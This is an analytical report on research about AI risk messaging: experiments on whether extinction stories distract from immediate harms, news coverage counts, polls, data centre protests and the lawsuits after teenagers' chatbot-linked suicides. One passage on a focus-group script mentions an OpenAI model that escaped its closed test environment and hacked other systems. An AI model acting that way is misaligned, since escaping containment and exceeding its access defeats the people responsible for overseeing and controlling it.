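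In the asteroid films and *The China Syndrome*, the scene people remember shows the harm the story is about. Someone who remembers only the wave from *Deep Impact* still knows that the danger comes from space. But readers could forget the workers in *The Jungle* because they remembered the meat, and viewers could forget the machine in *WarGames* if they remembered only the young hacker. An author who wants a particular law would do well to make the most frightening scene about the problem the law would solve.

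A clear subject isn't enough by itself. *The Day After* was plainly about nuclear war, but it offered no specific remedy. Its closing text expressed only the hope that nations would find the "means to avert the fateful day", so the freeze campaign and the Reagan administration could both claim to have those means already. Astronomers, by contrast, could ask Congress for telescope time and say what it would cost.

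Measures against a risk are also easier to pass when nobody powerful stands to lose from them. Drug companies fought hardest against the part of Kefauver's bill that would have ended their monopolies, and that part failed even at the height of the thalidomide scandal. No industry profits from asteroids, and according to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*, funding for defence against them has long had strong support from both parties.

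Real events may matter more than any of this. Thalidomide had injured thousands of children before Mintz wrote about it, and the Three Mile Island accident did more for the message of *The China Syndrome* than publicity could have. *The Day After* had no such event. Able Archer took place less than two weeks before the broadcast, but the public knew nothing about how the Soviets had reacted. This explanation fits Birkland's work on focusing events, but it is only a reasonable guess because the cases are few and differ in many other ways.

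Even the asteroid campaign slowed when the remedy became expensive. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find more than 90 percent of nearby objects over 140 metres across by 2020, which required much better telescopes. AFP's *NASA pressed to avert catastrophic Deep Impact* (2007) reported that NASA officials said they couldn't do more with the money they had. In *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer* (2025), Mainzer told Congress that NASA had missed the target and that the space telescope it was building for the search was still about two and a half years from launch.

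## Experiments on whether one AI risk story crowds out another

Researchers surveyed viewers of *The Day After* to find out whether the film had changed their minds about its own subject, nuclear war. Critics of stories about AI and human extinction make a further claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, that these stories lower concern about AI's immediate harms.

The argument that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms is older than ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces it to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that such talk suits technology companies. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*,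 a philosophy paper of March 2026, lists Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg among those who have made the distraction argument. Clegg was a senior executive at Meta for several years, so the argument has had support inside the industry too.

AlgorithmWatch makes a milder version of this argument in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The group takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while today's models already need urgent governance.

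The crowding-out hypothesis can mean that a person who reads about extinction worries less about biased hiring software. It can also mean that governments and newspapers spend their limited time on extinction. Experiments can test the claim about individuals directly, but they provide much less evidence about institutions.

### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total between February and June 2024. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

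They assigned people at random to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not tone.

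Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was over the next ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third study.

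The table shows how far readers of the existential headlines differed, on average, from the control group. An effect of 0.28 would result if 28 people in every 100 moved up by one point and nobody else moved. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat a p-value under 0.05 as significant. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and if all 69 had been false, three or four would still have passed that test by chance. An adjusted p-value is higher to allow for this.

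| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
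| Immediate harms: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but six of the seven rose. Only one of those increases is clearly more than chance. Because the control group had read nothing, that increase may show only that alarming news about AI makes people warier of AI in general.

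The exception is the rated impact of immediate harms in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the conventional threshold, but it is practically the same evidence as 0.049. The third study gives a better reason to doubt the fall. More people answered the same question, and the rating rose slightly. The p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second study. Even if the fall was real, it may not mean that people cared less. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may give biased software a lower impact score only because the top of the scale now stands for something worse.

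In the third study, all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title.

The article's main results show whether stories about extinction make people less worried about immediate harms, but not whether the reverse happens, which matters for campaigners who want to lead with immediate harms. Rating scales also let people report high concern about every risk, whereas a voter or a volunteer often has to choose which one to act on.

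### When people have to choose

In the message test mentioned earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages. In October 2025 they wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in sets of four. Each person saw fifteen sets, and from each set picked the messages that gave the most and least compelling reasons to act, for example by signing a petition.

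Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent, and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, although one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary describes it as the weakest theme in every group.

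The method shows only how the messages compare, so they might all persuade many people or all persuade few. It also doesn't test whether one message distracts people from another, because people who find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction may care just as much about jobs after hearing both.

All four authors work for organisations with an interest in the answer. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI's risks. Another is at the campaign agency Blue State, and the fourth is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act, so they had little reason to hope that warnings of extinction would do badly. But the result supports the kind of campaign that some of them would run.

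A larger British trial points in a similar direction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. Social Change Lab isn't disinterested either. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised findings that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

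The jobs theme came first in the American test but did only moderately well in the British one. Part of the reason may be that Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental theme. Their focus groups suggest another explanation. People cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and they seldom saw the issue as political. Extinction came last in both countries even though the tests used quite different methods, so that result is more likely to hold up than any ranking of the other themes.

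Some audiences do respond to warnings about extinction from AI. In March 2026, 89 people filled in surveys before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median estimate afterwards was a 70 percent chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. But they had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

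### Killer robots, doomsday reading and single victims

Before ChatGPT, the argument about AI stories was mostly about films. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons called the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accused the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested this accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, published in 2018 and described for Good Authority. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They also asked respondents which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half got this question before the questions about the weapons and half got it afterwards, so that only the first half had the films fresh in mind.

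Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so when the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter randomized the order of the questions but not how much science fiction people had watched, so the link may exist because people who already distrust machines enjoy such films more. The phrase and the reminder also lasted only a few seconds, which makes the experiment better evidence about the effect of campaign slogans than about the effect of decades of *Terminator* films.

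Longer reading can shift opinions in one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person changes readers' views, and found little or no immediate effect among 718 readers. Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

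Participants' expectations about AI replacing human workers did not change. The data fit "no change" about seven times better than "some change", according to the Bayes factor Hou and colleagues report. This counts mildly against distraction, since job loss is one of the nearer dangers. But Hou and colleagues asked whether AI would match workers such as doctors and teachers, not how much that prospect bothered participants. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive, which is odd because the articles were about something close to that.

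Stories of future catastrophe can also be made more vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment by Tabi Ward and colleagues, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk. Every story raised concern, and stories about one named or described victim raised it slightly more than stories with statistics. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was the only one about something that had not happened. Messages about extinction may do badly in tests partly because campaigners describe it in the abstract.

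But a danger that feels close doesn't always change what people want the government to do. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people worked with an AI system to write a story about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. One experiment was about cuts to science funding and the other about cyberattacks on satellites. In both, the danger felt closer to the writers than to people who had read an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The danger therefore felt closer to the average writer than to about 64 percent of the readers.

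Support for action on satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. The effect on science funding was not significant relative to a second comparison group, which had written about something unrelated. Ashkinaze and colleagues switched to a more detailed set of policy questions for the satellite study, which may explain some of the gap. Still, efforts to turn personal worry into political demands will probably have different results on different issues.

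### Using near harms to win broader rules

Based on their results, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that campaigners raise pressure with the harms people already feel, such as lost jobs or chatbots that damage children, and use it to win rules that cover AI in general. For example, public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors and auditors could later also turn to catastrophic risks. The strategy is modelled on environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause.

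Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) supports part of this plan. The American firm had conservative and liberal focus groups turn a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The firm recommends starting with present problems, moving on to catastrophic ones, and ending with specific rules. Participants backed those rules whether or not they feared catastrophe.

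In July the script cited warnings from heads of AI companies, which had little effect on conservatives. In August it described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment and hacked other systems, and the later dangers then seemed plausible to people who had thought them far-fetched. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, and it also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not fully explain the shift. But concern about near harms does not seem to have crowded out concern about distant ones here.

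The main objection is that public pressure tends to produce the rule people ask for. People angry about chatbots and children want chatbots kept away from children, and many of them will stop campaigning once they have an age limit. Leicht adds in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement needs simple demands that stay the same, while experts keep changing their minds about which safety rules would work. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with measures only loosely related to the danger. He also fears that stronger causes, such as general hostility to technology companies, would take over the movement. He does not oppose campaigns on near-term harms as such, but he prefers small groups that each pursue one issue.

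These groups may also not want the same thing. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that some of the industry's opponents dismiss extinction warnings as industry hype. The writer Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI, doubts that protests against data centres alone will do much for safety.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that their approach could lead only to parental controls or symbolic bans, and say that to avoid this, campaigners must present each harm as a symptom of weak oversight and keep pushing after the first win. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that the public should make an issue impossible to ignore and experts should write the rules. Its main example is Britain's Online Safety Act. Public anger over harmful content and the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, helped bring about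 the law, which covers far more than the content she saw, and ministers have kept extending it.

There are historical precedents for both sides. Sinclair assured a publisher that the spoiled meat would sell his novel about workers, and the law that followed dealt with meat, not working conditions. But alarm over thalidomide led Congress to pass a broader rule that Kefauver's staff had already drafted. The difference suggests that a near harm can lead to a broader rule if someone has the text ready and legislators accept that it addresses the scandal. Without such a draft, an age limit is much easier to write than a testing regime for the most powerful models.

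Other campaigners have decided to talk about extinction anyway. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million. If ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, is right that most people have not heard the argument, message tests may understate the effect repetition could have. But views measure only clicks, and no experiment has compared the two strategies over months or years.

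### From readers to legislatures

Even a perfect experiment on individuals wouldn't show whether one AI risk distracts institutions from another. A person can worry about extinction and biased software on the same day, but a legislature has a limited number of hearings and people who can draft a bill. If a committee has ten days for AI and spends seven on extinction, it has three left for everything else, even if every voter is as worried about immediate harms as before. Hearings on extinction could also have the opposite effect, by bringing in staff and experts who then work on other AI problems. Ratings from Prolific, the survey site that Hoes and Gilardi used, can't show which of these happens.

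Averages also hide the few people who have the most influence over a law. The polls on *The Day After* could not have shown how Reagan would react to it, and *WarGames* led to a directive because Reagan, who had seen it, could ask the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a question. A story that distracted a single committee chair could change a law without noticeably changing the average in a sample of thousands.

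The experiments also can't show whether extinction stories crowd out stories about immediate harms before they reach readers. Hoes and Gilardi gave five headlines to every group except the control group, so the number of stories about immediate harms never depended on the number about extinction. An editor with room for only one AI story has to choose between them, and readers may never see the one about immediate harms.

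## What the news covers, what people fear and what they protest against

Newspaper coverage of dangers can be out of proportion to the deaths they cause. In *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared the deaths reported in two local American papers, one in Massachusetts and one in Oregon, with national statistics. Disease killed almost a hundred times as many people as murder did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about murder as about disease. Both papers' coverage was skewed in much the same way. People's guesses about what kills Americans are skewed in a similar direction, but that doesn't show that newspapers are responsible, since editors also print what already interests their readers.

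Hannah Ritchie and colleagues at Our World in Data made a similar comparison in *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), using 2023 coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths they studied and got 7 percent of the coverage. This mismatch isn't necessarily bad journalism, since journalists look for what is unusual, but it matters if readers use the news to judge how big a danger is, as the availability heuristic suggests they do.

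Both comparisons depended on death certificates. Nobody keeps equivalent records of harm from AI, so researchers can't say how far AI coverage departs from the actual pattern of harm, though they can count how many stories cover each topic.

### What AI stories are about

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) started with 1.2 million links to English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only links to national news outlets that a fact-checking site had rated for political leaning. They couldn't retrieve most of the remaining articles because of paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. The language model GPT-4o picked out 16,312 that described at least one bad effect of AI. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 effects by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

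| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, faked election material | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy breaches, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, chatbots that encourage violence | 8.3% |
| Existential | Loss of control, human extinction | 7.2% |
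| Environmental | Electricity, water, mining | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can describe several harms. The ranking covers only six of the twelve kinds of harm the researchers identified, because GPT-4o did not recognise the others reliably enough. Even for those six, the researchers' own check found about 15 percent of its labels plainly wrong. Errors on that scale could change the order of the smaller categories but could hardly close the gap between 51 percent and 2 percent.

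Only about one article in fourteen mentioned existential risk, which counts against the strongest version of the distraction hypothesis, at least for the news. However, many of the 25 scholars whom Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* felt that the dominant stories, including those about superintelligence, distracted people from what the technology could actually do. But the scholars were also thinking of films and company marketing, and they were giving their impressions rather than counting anything. Counting articles also has a limitation, because it gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item at the back of the paper. Extinction could take up a small share of the articles and a much larger share of what people remember.

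Allaham and colleagues compared six world regions rather than individual countries and found broadly similar coverage. Societal harms were the most common topic in every region, followed by legal ones. Existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent in North America, and was rarest in Africa. Content safety appeared in 15.6 percent of articles in the Middle East, about twice the North American share. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent) and the environment less often (0.7 against 2.4 percent). The sample had nothing from Latin America and was entirely in English, so the European figures are weak evidence of what most Germans or Poles read.

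### Why incident databases can't check the news

The two best-known databases of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, both draw heavily on news reports, as Allaham and colleagues point out. They therefore can't serve as a fully independent check on news coverage.

Suppose that in one year fake sexual images humiliate 100 people, and a faulty hiring program wrongly rejects 10,000. Reporters write about fifty of the image cases, because the victims know what happened and are angry, but only five of the rejections, because most applicants never learn that software turned them down. A database built from those articles will list ten times as many fake image cases as wrongful rejections, although the rejections were a hundred times as common. Checking news coverage against this database will make reporters appear to cover the right harms, because the data came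 from their own articles.

Trends have the same problem. If newspapers hire more AI correspondents, the number of recorded incidents will rise even in a year when AI does less damage. The databases can still show that a certain kind of harm has happened at least once, and how. Measuring how often it happens would require an independent source, such as audits of hiring software, police and hospital records, or surveys that ask a random sample of people what has happened to them.

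### Where AI ranks among people's worries

People rank AI low among the problems that matter to them. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents put the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation. AI therefore had low salience as defined here.

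But people do expect AI to make their bigger worries worse. In the same survey, 60 percent were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57 percent about mass unemployment (Seismic Foundation, *On the Razor's Edge*, 2025). A Swedish follow-up by Futurion (2026), a think tank working with Seismic, asked how people expected AI to change various social problems within five years. Swedes saw war, terrorism and crime as their country's biggest problems and thought AI would aggravate them. They were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment, and hopeful about health care. They were also more pessimistic than people in the other five countries, but those surveys were a year older, so part of the gap may reflect changes in opinion over time. Asking about AI and crime together also encourages people to connect the two, which they might not do on their own.

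The clearest American figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two national surveys of about 1,300 adults, one in February and March 2026 and one in June and July. Respondents rated the impact they expected AI to have on thirteen areas over the next ten years, from very positive to very negative. These are the results for eight of those areas.

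| Area | Expect a positive impact | Expect a negative impact |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 12% | 51% |
| Environmental protection | 15% | 48% |
| Mental health | 17% | 48% |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% |
| Medical research | 57% | 16% |

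Neither extinction nor loss of control was among the thirteen areas, so the survey can't show where they would have ranked. The list of options strongly affects which concern comes first. In a survey that LeoDex's *64% of Americans Fear AI Job Loss, Only 15% Trust AI Companies* attributes to Anthropic, an AI company, job loss was the top fear in both parties and in every state surveyed. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports on a list of sixteen concerns, where misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came well ahead of everything else. In a California poll described by Futurism, deepfakes came first at 64 percent and disinformation second at 59.

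Some pollsters let people answer in their own words. This avoids limiting them to a list of options, but the wording of the question can still influence their answers. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Americans' main reasons for calling AI unsafe were wrong information, misuse by bad actors and too little control and regulation. The word "unsafe" probably makes people less likely to mention jobs. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll across several countries in which job losses, misuse and loss of human control were among the most common fears. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control", so the idea is familiar to many people even though it does badly when campaigners test it against other messages.

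People also worry more about society than about themselves. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 58 percent expected AI to be bad for employment, but only 29 percent worried about losing their own job or hours. Leaving out those who don't work raises the 29 percent to about 41 percent, still well below 58. This fits the earlier focus group finding that people care about jobs but seldom treat the threat to them as a political matter.

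### Is the worry growing?

How worried Americans appear to be about AI depends on the question pollsters ask. When Pew asked how they felt about the increased use of AI, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025, according to New Space Economy's *What Do Americans Think About Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found slightly more people excited (36 percent) than concerned (33 percent) that same year, with both groups growing. Pew's wording about increased use may have made people think of AI being pushed on them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that the share of voters worried by AI fell over three years to around four in ten.

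Worry about jobs has risen more consistently. In June 2026, 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent two years earlier, according to TechSpot. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported that about half of respondents to the Fathom survey expected "significant job loss." Expectations also vary with income. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in day-to-day life and 38 percent expected more good than harm, but in households with more than $200,000 a year, 60 percent expected more good.

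Most Americans want the government to do more. In the summer of 2026, 68 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 58 percent said too little. In a 2026 YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, 71 percent thought AI was developing too quickly. But such answers are easy to give, and they don't show which rule people have in mind or what they would give up for it. Trippenbach and colleagues note that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero for years and rose only when newspapers reported on teenagers who had died after confiding in chatbots.

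### Did fear of losing control of AI collapse?

Two claims about public concern over losing control of AI contradict each other. Trippenbach and colleagues write that this concern has held steady at around 60 percent "in various polls", but AI safety campaigners have credited the Seismic Foundation with finding that it almost halved in two years, from 67 to 36 percent.

The two-year fall from 67 percent looks like a mistake. Seismic surveyed people only once, in June 2025, so the 67 percent must have come from an earlier poll, probably with a different question or different countries. The Seismic Foundation didn't mention a fall when it announced the results. Trippenbach and his co-author from Seismic also cited this survey as evidence that concern was steady, which would be strange if it had shown a large fall.

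The 60 percent figure is also unreliable, because it combines polls with different wording. A pollster who asks "How concerned are you that humans could lose control of AI?" will get a high number, since few people want to say they are relaxed about it. Asking the same people which three AI problems worry them most will produce a much lower number. This difference would explain how a majority can be concerned about losing control while, as Seismic told The Philadelphia Inquirer, the public ranks existential risk last among its AI worries. To find out whether the fear is growing or shrinking, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question every year for several years.

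All of these surveys were also finished by September 2026, when a researcher's resignation post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Marches and planning meetings

Far more people have mobilised against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, than against the risk of human extinction from AI. PauseAI, the largest international group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest so far, held in London in February 2026. By that spring, more than 800 local groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, over twice as many as at the start of the year. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. In Tucson, Arizona, hundreds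 of people came to public meetings in August 2025 about a single development called Project Blue.

These numbers aren't strictly comparable. Signing a petition is easier than marching on a Saturday in February, and a "group" may be four neighbours with a Facebook page. Opponents of a data centre also have a formal chance to stop it, because the developer usually needs permission from a local board, which has to hold a hearing on a known date and can say no. There is no such hearing on whether to build superintelligence. Some of the gap in turnout may therefore reflect opportunity more than fear, although the British trial described earlier suggests that the subject matters as well, since environmental harms moved people most and extinction least.

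At these hearings, residents mostly talk about water, electricity bills, the constant hum of cooling fans, and the loss of farmland or woods. They often complain about secrecy too, because developers ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes won't say which company will use the building. Few ask the board to do anything about AI itself. National campaigners have more mixed reasons. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups called for a halt to new data centres, largely over energy, water and the climate. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one the same month, but partly to slow AI down so that democracy could catch up.

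The two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys give some idea of which motive is stronger among the public. In about four months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent, and strong opposition from 31 to 44 percent. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country slipped from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be chance. People who used AI heavily were almost as opposed to data centres (60 percent) as people who never used it (64 percent). If opposition were mainly a protest against AI, it should have risen along with hostility to AI, and heavy users should have been much less opposed. The surveys didn't cover people's reasons, though, and some who already disliked AI may have started opposing data centres because of it.

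The opposition also crosses party lines, with 69 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans against.

The harm that people turn out to protest against was the rarest in the news study, at 1.9 percent of articles. This is partly because Allaham and colleagues looked only at national outlets, whereas a fight over rezoning appears first in the local paper, and stopped in October 2024, before most of these disputes. But stories also matter most for dangers that people can't see for themselves, and people don't need a reporter to tell them about a building site at the end of their road or a higher electricity bill.

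### Do the complaints about water and power stand up?

The complaint that data centres use too much water is weak for the country but sometimes strong for a particular town. Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in a 2024 report to Congress that American data centres of all kinds used about 17 billion gallons of water for cooling in 2023. The country takes about that much from rivers, lakes and wells every hour and a quarter, though much of that water flows back, whereas most cooling water evaporates. The power stations that supplied the data centres used about twelve times as much water as the cooling did, usually far from the buildings people were protesting against.

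Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that most used no more water than a large office building, though a few used much more. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres took more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The public learned this only after a newspaper fought for the figures, which the city had gone to court to keep secret. Residents are being fairly reasonable when they fear the worst about a developer that won't disclose its water use.

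Electricity use is a better argument against data centres, but only in some regions. Data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and Shehabi and colleagues expected their share to reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. PJM, the grid operator serving 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to ensure that enough power stations will be available. The cost for the year from June 2025 jumped to $14.7 billion, and the grid's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to data centres, including ones not yet built. Utilities pass such costs on to households and businesses.

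However, a 2025 study by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. A big new customer helps to pay for existing wires and power stations, which can lower everyone else's bills. Once the spare capacity has gone, the utility has to build more, and the same customer pushes bills up. Virginia's auditors thought the state's data centres were paying their share in 2024 but expected the industry's growth to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. The complaint about bills is therefore partly a forecast. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how AI would affect utility costs, 26 percent of respondents had no opinion.

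### What the opponents have won

Most victories have been local. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year, and Tucson's council voted unanimously against the Project Blue data centre. By one count, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These totals probably overstate the effect, because developers propose more sites than they mean to build, and a project that leaves one town may reappear in another. After Tucson's vote, Project Blue's developer went ahead with plans outside the city limits, but switched to a cooling system that needs far less water.

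States have mostly dealt with who pays for supplying data centres with power. Ohio's regulators decided in July 2025 that new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to twelve years. Oregon told its regulators to put the largest electricity users in a separate class so that other customers wouldn't subsidise them. Texas required big new users to be able to cut their demand in an emergency. Bans have been harder to enact. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

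The rules address the complaints of residents who wanted lower bills and a quiet street, so their pressure was not misdirected. The rules don't do the same for campaigners who hope the protests will slow AI or make it safer. A data centre that pays its full share of grid costs can still run any model its owner likes, and a company that can't build in Arizona can build in Texas or abroad. The rules on electricity costs may make AI development easier by removing the objection that most voters share. The rules do fill part of a gap, because few AI policies cover environmental harm.

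### The films of 2026

Hollywood also turned against the technology industry in 2026. In *Mercy*, released in January, a detective has ninety minutes to persuade an AI judge that he didn't kill his wife. *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in late March, follows a father-to-be who asks experts whether AI will destroy the world. Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning* is about the employee who leaked Facebook's internal research. In November, *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (Chow, 2026) suggested that such films could hurt the industry's AI plans or backfire on Hollywood.

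So far this is a prediction. The two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center happened to come before and after the release of *The AI Doc*, and Americans' view of AI's effect on the country barely changed between them. That is weak evidence against a large effect, since most respondents had probably not seen the film. Films with corporate villains might damage trust in companies more than they raise fear of the technology. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31 to 27 percent in a year, and from 30 to 20 percent among adults under 30. But young people had many other reasons to lose trust, including a poor market for first jobs.

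Studios announce release dates months ahead, so researchers could survey people before and after the next film about AI, as they did with *The Day After*, and survey the same people again a few months later.

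## Chatbot deaths, deepfakes and the laws that followed

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (May 2025) predicted that public anger would soon lead to rules on AI. It listed grievances including privacy intrusions, security breaches, false information and racial bias. It did not mention fake sexual images, though President Trump had signed a law against them eight days earlier, or children who confide in chatbots, the subject of a California law enacted within five months. News stories about particular teenagers led to both laws.

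### What two families blamed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on August 26.

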